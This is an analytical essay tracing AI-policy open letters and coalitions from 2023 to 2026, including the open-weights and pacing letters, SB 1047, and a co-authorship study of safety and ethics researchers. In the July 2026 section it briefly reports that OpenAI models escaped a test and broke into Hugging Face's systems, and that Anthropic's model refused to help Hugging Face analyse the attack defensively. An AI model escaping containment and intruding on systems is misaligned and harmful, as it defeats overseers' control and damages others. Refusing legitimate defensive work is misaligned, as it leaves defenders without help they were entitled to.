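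Tegmark regarded child safety as the best political pressure point for requiring companies to test AI before release, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Legislators could later extend the tests to broader risks. For example, a law that makes a company check whether its chatbot encourages suicide would establish that officials can hold back an AI product, and legislators could then add a test for whether it helps people make weapons. Testing would protect children whatever Tegmark's longer-term aim, but his view suggests that FLI included this present harm partly because it could win votes for rules on future ones.

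The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters about the principles in February, between the New Orleans meeting and publication. In the press release, FLI reported that 77% agreed with the principle on exploiting children. Nguyen reported that the rule against monopolies had the least support, at 69%. FLI kept that rule, so it was not simply choosing the principles that polled best.

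The choice of harms fits this explanation better than a concession to the AI ethics camp. If the drafters had mainly wanted to satisfy the critics of 2023, they would probably have begun with discrimination, which nearly all of those critics mentioned. FLI's declaration instead has separate principles on child development, family and faith communities, emotional dependence and addiction. These were concerns of the parents' groups, teachers and churches whose support FLI was seeking. Conservative participants may also have resisted language about bias, but no drafter has said so.

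Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, proudly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was no other issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

### Critics who signed and critics who wrote their own text

Some people and groups from the AI ethics side signed the red lines call, including Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Connected by Data, which had organised the letter to Sunak. Two years earlier, Connected by Data had complained about attention to remote existential risks, but the call it signed warned of engineered pandemics and loss of human control. Signing was consistent with its earlier complaint because the call also covered human rights and did not rank the dangers.

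Meredith Whittaker, Crawford's co-founder and now president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. The AFL-CIO had signed the letter to Sunak, but only its Tech Institute, a separate body, signed the declaration. The Verge corrected its report on this point.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans meeting also lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Black in AI Safety and Ethics, though attending did not commit any of them to the text. According to the page, Demand Progress, a campaign group that also took part, considered the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" "counterproductive for both sides". This suggests that the group wanted to end the quarrel, but it does not show how many others did.

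*The AI Resist List*, by AI researchers, journalists and critical scholars, describes the leading AI companies as "empires" that destroy ecosystems, hollow out institutions and gather economic and political power. Like FLI, it objects to replacing humans with machines. But it calls on people to resist the companies now and build alternatives rooted in local communities, while FLI's 2025 statement would leave those companies free to sell any AI short of superintelligence. An artist or a community near a data centre has more reason to support the list's approach than FLI's.

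### The objections about openness

The lighter treatment of small models is the closest thing to a concession to the openness camp. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to avoid "undue bureaucratic hurdles" for small and predictable models, in order to protect academic research. LAION had similarly asked the European Parliament that year for rules in proportion to risk. But the similarity is weak evidence of a concession, because the AI-risk camp had never worried much about small models and Bengio and colleagues named no critic. In Science, they narrowed the protection to "low-risk" research, so a university studying how to remove a powerful model's safeguards might no longer qualify.

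The proposals by Bengio and colleagues would in practice rule out open weights for the most capable systems. Both versions of their paper asked governments to be ready to require security good enough to stop state-backed hackers, and a developer cannot keep a model from those hackers while publishing it for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues did not discuss what researchers would lose, whereas Seger and colleagues had at least argued explicitly against releasing such models openly and discussed that loss.

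In the red lines call, the organisers suggested banning the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disable critical infrastructure, and banning systems that nobody can immediately shut down once people lose control of them. Both examples raise a difficulty for open models because a developer cannot shut down downloaded copies, as the opponents of SB 1047 had pointed out a year earlier. The Pro-Human declaration asks for an off-switch that "human operators" can use. An open model could comply if the person running a downloaded copy counts as its operator, which the wording might allow, but the switch would protect nobody if that person were a criminal. FLI did not say whether it meant "operators" to include people running downloaded copies.

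The declaration's rule against AI monopolies addresses the fear that LAION and Mozilla had expressed. FLI gave the same reasons they had, that monopolies concentrate power, stifle innovation and harm new businesses, but it did not adopt their remedies. None of the five texts proposes public compute or says that published models can help outsiders find dangers. The declaration would also make developers liable for "inadequate safety controls", but it does not explain whether a company that publishes weights is liable if someone else removes the controls. That question had dominated the argument over SB 1047, and a drafter in 2026 must have known about it.

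The red lines call's silence about open weights made it easier for some supporters of openness to sign. Audrey Tang, who had signed Mozilla's Joint Statement as a Taiwanese minister, supported the call. So did Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.ai accepted that "all advanced AI providers" should answer to shared limits, but it did not have to accept any particular limit or agree that a model that crossed one should stay unpublished.

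## The open-weights letter and the pacing letter of July 2026

Two letters to the US government in July 2026 addressed questions that FLI's declaration had left open. On 24 July, technology companies asked the government not to restrict open weights, and on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked it to help develop ways to slow AI down. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, which alarmed people inside and outside the industry.

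### American leadership and open weights

Chinese competition prompted the first letter. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials began to consider restricting Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to two senior officials to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

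Larger companies followed two days later with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the next day, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. Nearly all of them are businesses. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both signed, as had the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they set up.

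Mozilla's Joint Statement of 2023 had been mainly about safety and accountability. The 2026 signatories began with national leadership, which they said would depend on AI spreading to factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and not on a single frontier model. They then gave three economic reasons for open weights:

1. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.
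2. Developers, cloud companies and chipmakers have to compete harder, which lowers costs.
3. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

They turned to safety only after these. The new order suited an administration worried about China, although the letter does not mention China. Shepard (2026) noted this omission in Fortune and added that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips.

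The argument from national leadership has a weakness. Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If the government leaves open weights alone, an American start-up can build a cheap product on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This helps the start-up and its customers but does not make America a leader in developing open models. The signatories' other requests matter more for that goal. They wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. LAION had asked for something similar in 2023, but the new letter proposed no public laboratory and gave no budget.

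### What the signatories conceded

The signatories acknowledged a problem that Mozilla's signatories had not addressed in 2023. They wrote that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They called these risks "real and distinct". This had been the AI-risk camp's main objection to open weights, though the signatories did not credit any critic with raising it.

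They argued that the government should still not prohibit open weights, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also said that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that if a country relies on only a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the July attack on it with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify its work as defensive. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

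The incident is good evidence that a company under attack may need a model that nobody else can stop it from using. It is weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic could solve the problem Jernite described by relaxing its guardrails for defenders whose identity it has checked, and an attacker can download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. This is also only one incident, and the account comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and signed the letter.

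The signatories wanted safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms". In 2024, Mozilla and CDT had asked for clear evidence of marginal risk. The new wording is riskier because it could rule out acting on a test result before anyone has been hurt.

The signatories also repeated the comparison with open-source software, but Huxiu objected that nobody can read weights the way they read code. Still, the signatories were more cautious than Mozilla's had been. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and did not call their opponents naive.

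### The defence of distillation

The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company might send a million questions to a powerful model and train a smaller, cheaper one on the answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but American companies had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling American models, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026).

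Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the letter's defence of distillation its only surprising part. The signatories called distillation a legitimate technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a concern, but wanted narrow laws against them rather than sweeping restrictions.

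The signatories did not say what makes distillation unlawful, the main point in dispute. For example, a developer who trains on a model's answers may breach the supplier's terms without stealing anything from the supplier's computers. Distillation is also separate from open weights, since a company can distil someone else's model and keep the result private. The signatories probably raised it because officials were discussing Chinese open models and alleged theft together.

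### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Axios reported that OpenAI and Google joined the letter over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

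Amodei proposed three other measures:

- The government should stop China from buying powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

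He disagreed with the signatories about defence, and biology was his main example. A capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while even a successful vaccine programme takes years. Giving defenders the same model would not close that gap. This is a strong reply to the letter, whose argument works best for software flaws.

Amodei wanted tests to determine whether open models were more dangerous. But if a test showed that a model was good at designing viruses, a closed developer could still sell it with safeguards, while an open developer might have to withhold the weights. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer. Until such methods work, compulsory testing could restrict the most capable open models even if no law singles them out.

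### What the pacing letter asked for

Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published the day after his statement. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

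The pacing letter's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not describe the tools. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the laboratories wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 267 were anonymous and almost half came from Anthropic. Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, including that of Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist now at Safe Superintelligence.

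The wording avoids many of the objections that critics had made to FLI's pause letter and its proposed remedy.

| Objection in 2023 | Wording in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers would catch up during a pause | Asks for an international effort because nobody will slow down alone | How to persuade China to take part |
| FLI did not define the systems it wanted to pause | Sets no limit on any system | Who would decide when to slow down, and by how much |
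| "Powerful digital minds" were imaginary | Refers to automated AI research | Whether the companies' forecasts are right |
| Warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms | Refers to "emerging risks" without naming any | Discrimination, labour exploitation and the taking of data |
| A pause would stop useful research | Covers only the frontier of automated AI development | Whether the tools would apply to open models |

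The pacing letter answers the objection about careless developers well, because it makes coordination the first task, but it postpones defining pacing. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed it but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what the term means.

The charge of hype is weaker against the pacing letter than it was against FLI's, because some signatories described their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of that work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud said he no longer wrote code and gave Claude high-level instructions instead. But both men work for the company that sells the models. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that AI companies overhyped what their products could do, and she could make the same complaint about a forecast from their staff.

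### Who chose the wording

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published on thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the letter's appeal partly to three choices. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, used "pacing" instead of words such as "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the full threat to human existence. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

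This reading of the text is convincing, but Mowshowitz was not speaking for the drafters. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Neither that article nor Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, which also names them, quotes either group explaining the wording. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it knew how opponents could attack a detailed proposal. But without a statement from the organisers, the match between the 2023 objections and the 2026 wording is very weak evidence that those critics influenced it.

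### What the signatories wanted

The signatories' comments show how much disagreement the short text allowed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a careful plan to a sudden reaction in a crisis.

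Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks and stifle innovation. Opponents of SB 1047 had objected to its thresholds on similar grounds. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took a slowdown to mean moving more effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research.

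News reports simplified these positions. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but their letter does not do this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". That cannot be true of everyone who signed, since Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

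The list is also a poor measure of opinion inside the companies. An estimate quoted on thezvi, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some employees who did not sign may have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs, and others may never have seen it. The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number, since they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

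### Companies that backed both letters

OpenAI supported both letters as a company. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally against open models. When the open-weights letter came out two days later without OpenAI's name, Sam Altman said he was "glad to see this", and the company soon signed. It then responded to the pacing letter by saying that the world would need to pace AI at some point if progress became fast enough.

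| Company | Open-weights letter | Company's response to the pacing letter | Employees who had signed the pacing letter by 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after publication | Supported it | 330 |
| Google | Signed after publication | General statement about developing AI safely | 191 |
| Meta | Signed at the start | Declined to comment | 62 |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Supported it | 533 |

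Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* includes Google's statement. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed and wrote that AI was progressing at a rate for which society might not be ready. Meta would not comment, so his signature does not establish the company's position.

A company can support both letters without contradicting itself, because the open-weights letter opposes "premature restrictions" on publishing models and the pacing letter concerns how fast companies develop them. OpenAI said it hoped to work on pacing alongside "the open-source community".

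The two aims could still conflict. Suppose the leading companies agree to slow down after one of them has published a model that can do AI research. Anyone with enough computing power could run that model to continue the research, and the companies could not withdraw it. An agreement would then have to cover large computing clusters as well as the companies that signed it, or governments would have to stop developers from publishing such models. Neither letter discusses this.

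### The charge of protecting market leaders

Critics accused both closed-model companies and the pacing letter's signatories of seeking rules that would protect the industry's leaders. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture.

Closed-model companies stand to gain from limits on open models, but OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, signed a letter against restricting open ones. Their signatures weaken the claim that all the leading companies wanted a crackdown. They are not strong evidence that the two companies oppose restrictions in general, because the letter objects only to "premature" ones, and a signatory can later decide that restrictions are no longer premature.

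The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported similar complaints about the pacing letter. Critics called it regulatory capture and virtue signalling, said it was naive about China, and asked why an industry that could stop its own work wanted Washington to do it. The newsletter said that all of these criticisms had merit but that it was encouraging to see people having the argument.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. If it applied only to the most advanced companies, their competitors would catch up. If governments banned everyone from training a model beyond a certain level, companies that had already reached that level would keep their advantage. The pacing letter does not specify either design, so the charge of capture is premature, though it is a good reason to watch who designs the tools.

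Some signatories shared this worry. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI "into a few hands", and he wanted people to design a better mechanism before a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture and did not trust governments with such powerful technology. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where few people could examine them.

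The letter cites competition as the reason the companies did not stop. Two people told The Irish Times (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026) that companies also feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. The antitrust risk supports asking the government to take part, but it does not prevent companies from preparing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter and said he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

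### Present harms and the later warnings

The AI ethics camp's old complaint also resurfaced in Engadget, where *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) criticised the petition as late because AI's harm to the environment, copyright and employment had been mounting for some time. The pacing letter does not answer this criticism.

As in 2023, some signatories cared about harms that the letter left out. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside the loss of human control. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. She also went further than the letter by asking for immediate binding regulation.

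In August, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked another warning letter, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block safeguards while warning the public about AI. This objection does not depend on how dangerous AI is, and anyone can check it by comparing what a company signs with the bills it lobbies against, as Saunders and Kokotajlo had done with OpenAI and SB 1047.

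In September several prominent people went beyond the pacing letter, which had asked only for the option to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had signed it as an Anthropic employee, resigned and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that some workers were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, and that others had formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. On 12 September Amodei, who had signed the letter less than seven weeks earlier, published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

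## Who signed with whom, 2023 to 2026

The published signature lists show roughly which people and groups worked together, and for how long. The table tracks fifteen of these people and groups. It combines the names Mozilla displays under the Joint Statement with the signatures on the *Open Letter* asking for a veto of SB 1047, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* and *Pacing the Frontier*, and uses published accounts for the other letters. A dash means only that no signature is known.

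| Signatory | AI-risk letters, 2023 | Joint Statement, October 2023 | Letter to Sunak, October 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | Letters of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | — | Signed | — | Signed the veto letter | — |
| Aaron Gokaslan | — | Signed | — | Signed the veto letter | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | — | One person signed | — | Wrote against the bill; three people signed the veto letter | Open-weights letter |
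| Mistral | — | Three people signed | — | — | — |
| Hugging Face | — | Two people signed | — | Asked for changes | Open-weights letter |
| Mozilla | — | Organised it | Signed | Asked for changes, later for "alternatives" | Open-weights letter |
| AI Now Institute | — | One person signed | Signed | — | — |
| Arvind Narayanan | — | Signed | — | — | — |
| Deborah Raji | — | Signed | — | — | — |
| Bruce Schneier | Extinction statement | Signed | — | — | — |
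| Audrey Tang | — | Signed | — | — | Supported the red lines call |
| Maria Ressa | — | Signed | — | — | Announced the red lines call |
| Gary Marcus | Pause letter | — | Signed | Signed the academics' letter for the bill | — |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter and extinction statement | — | — | Signed two letters for the bill | Supported the superintelligence statement |
| Micah Carroll | — | — | — | Signed the academics' letter for the bill | Pacing letter |

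Only two of the 82 people on Mozilla's page, LeCun and Gokaslan, also signed the veto letter, and none signed the academics' letter in favour of the bill. Gokaslan, a doctoral student at Cornell, had helped create OpenWebText, a public dataset for training language models.

Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla appeared together in support of open models in 2023 and again in 2026. Mozilla and AI Now were on the same side twice in one week of October 2023, but no known list after that includes both. Schneier, Tang and Ressa supported openness and also backed warnings about dangerous AI.

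The gaps in the table are weak evidence of anyone's opinion. Mozilla displays fewer than one in twenty of the Joint Statement's 1,821 signatories, so Bengio or Marcus could be among the rest. Some letters were open only to certain people, and Bengio could not have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was for employees of AI companies. Raji signed neither of the SB 1047 letters but helped write California's report on frontier AI the following year.

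The lists also change. *Pacing the Frontier* gained almost 200 signatures in its first five days. Job titles can mislead. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who lead FLI, signed the academics' letter as professors, so a count of affiliations would miss the institute's involvement. Carroll was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he supported SB 1047, and by 2026 he worked for OpenAI, which had opposed the bill. Colleagues don't always agree. Irina Rish and Blake Richards signed the Joint Statement as researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio was scientific director.

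### The October 2023 coalition and SB 1047

The Joint Statement's signatories had not needed to agree on when a government should restrict a model. SB 1047 gave them a chance to take a position on that question.

Supporters of openness mostly disliked the bill, but to different degrees. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) described Andreessen Horowitz's opposition as the most coordinated and intense. LeCun predicted that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die". Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face were much milder, and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" in their letter to Wiener. Of the three, only Mozilla is known to have gone further, in its later appeal to Newsom.

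Lovely saw the dispute as AI's capitalists defending their material interests against civil society, workers and the public. This fairly describes the investors, but not the research group EleutherAI or academics such as Surya Ganguli, who wanted access to models they could study.

Few of the ethics researchers who had signed the Joint Statement took a public side on the bill, but its opponents used their work. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an article on the website of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that safety is a property of applications, not models. The citation does not show what Narayanan thought of the bill. The article compared a model to a blender's electric motor, arguing that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards,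 which is a reason to test such a model before publishing it.

### What ethics groups said about the bill

Sarah Myers West of AI Now told ABC News it was "great to see" lawmakers trying to prevent harms before products reached the market, according to the AI Now Institute's *What to Know About Landmark AI Regulations Proposed in California*. But she said many present risks remained, including biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. The institute's summary does not name the bill, though the description fits SB 1047.

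Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, objected to the range of harms SB 1047 covered, pointing out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety. SB 1047 was concerned only with disasters. Someone in the AI ethics camp could therefore approve of testing before release but regret that the bill would not require developers to test for bias.

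Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, supported the bill outright and collected more than 7,300 signatures asking Newsom to sign it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's three sponsors, lists other supporters, including the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation and more than 180 artists. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had wanted workers and artists to have a say in how companies build AI, and here many of them supported a bill about catastrophic risk. The sponsors had an interest in making their coalition look broad and did not give each group's reasons.

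One reason may have been control. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, told Lovely that it was about who decides on safety standards, and that the people making those decisions could "fit in a minivan". She was applying the AI ethics camp's argument about concentrated power to the AI-risk camp's bill.

Legislative staff had also brought the two camps' ideas together. In its June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted principles from TechEquity, a group that wants technology to benefit everyone equitably, followed by the pause letter and the extinction statement. TechEquity argued that developers should have to prove their tools do no harm, and that people affected by AI should be able to shape it. Being quoted does not mean TechEquity supported the bill.

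Openness groups either opposed SB 1047 or wanted to rewrite it, while the ethics groups whose views are known liked at least part of it. The two camps therefore diverged over the bill, but there is little sign that they campaigned against each other.

### A common opponent

After the veto, Accountable Tech and FLI blamed the same companies. Nicole Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024). She said AI was already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment, and might cause other catastrophic harms. A day later, in FLI's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) accused the companies of believing they should be "accountable to no one". Aguirre did not mention present harms in that passage, but both wanted the law to bind the companies.

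Such groups came together again in 2025 over SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that a large coalition of civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. Two of its opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, had signed the R Street Institute letter against SB 1047.

The coalition supported the bill, but some of its members may not have liked the final text. To satisfy opponents, legislators had removed independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

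Congress considered a moratorium that summer on state AI regulation of every kind. The Senate voted to remove it from a budget bill, and Accountable Tech responded with a statement on 1 July.

A federal ban on state AI laws gives groups with different priorities the same reason to object. Suppose one state forbids landlords to use biased scoring software and another requires companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. A ban would block both laws, so the supporters of each would have a reason to oppose it without having to agree on which danger was worse. They could also disagree about open weights, because the ban would also stop states from passing laws to protect open models.

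This kind of alliance is easier to form than one in favour of a bill. Once the ban is defeated, the alliance's members have to decide which laws to support and how to divide their time and money. A person can also oppose a ban and still support federal regulation. Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law" to a state law, but did not expect Congress to pass one.

### Who writes papers with whom

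In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University studied who writes papers together, looking for alliances that last longer than those behind letters. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then had a language model discard irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of the papers, or 9.5%, contained terms from both lists.

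Roytburg and Miller then mapped the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field, but only once in the total. That works out to about 47 of every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each.

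These numbers add up only if each author counted belongs to just one field, but 51% of the authors on the map had used terms from both lists. The calculation must either leave those people out or assign each of them to one side, and either choice makes the divide look sharper than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also claim that links between the fields depend on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of them. The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people co-writing papers with many others, which would happen without any divide between the fields.

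The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is a better measure of the gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This suggests a real but moderate separation.

The study leaves out journals and preprints, and people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. It also doesn't cover the openness camp. Roytburg and Miller say the two communities shared "broad support" for the 2023 pause, but Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had refused to endorse it.

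### Attempts at a wider idea of safety

Some researchers have tried to end the dispute by broadening what "AI safety" means. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Both had signed FAccT's statement a month earlier. Their abstract argued that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit both current and potential dangers.

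This approach studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. For example, engineers might train a hospital's model to refuse every dangerous request, but patients could still suffer if managers used it to ration appointments and nobody could appeal. The approach also applies to catastrophic risk, which can depend on decisions made outside the model, such as a company skipping a safety test under commercial pressure.

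Others objected to the broader definition of AI safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it a "purposeful confusion of terms", because preventing human extinction is different from making generated pictures more diverse. He is right that the two problems need different tests. But his example of a present harm is mild, and his objection is much weaker when the harm is a patient being wrongly denied treatment.

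The broader definition of "AI safety" also worried some people on the ethics side. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, discussed a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen noted that many people welcomed her mention of current harms, but that the speech still tied policy to "safe AI".

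The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging all work against AI harms on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between subjects. This is sensible, but a funder with money for only one project would still have to weigh a likely harm to thousands of people against an uncertain risk to everyone.

Roytburg and Miller made more practical suggestions. Conferences could hold joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. Ethics researchers could use interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to audit models for bias. Both fields could also share tests, such as one that checks both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly, which would show any trade-off between the two.
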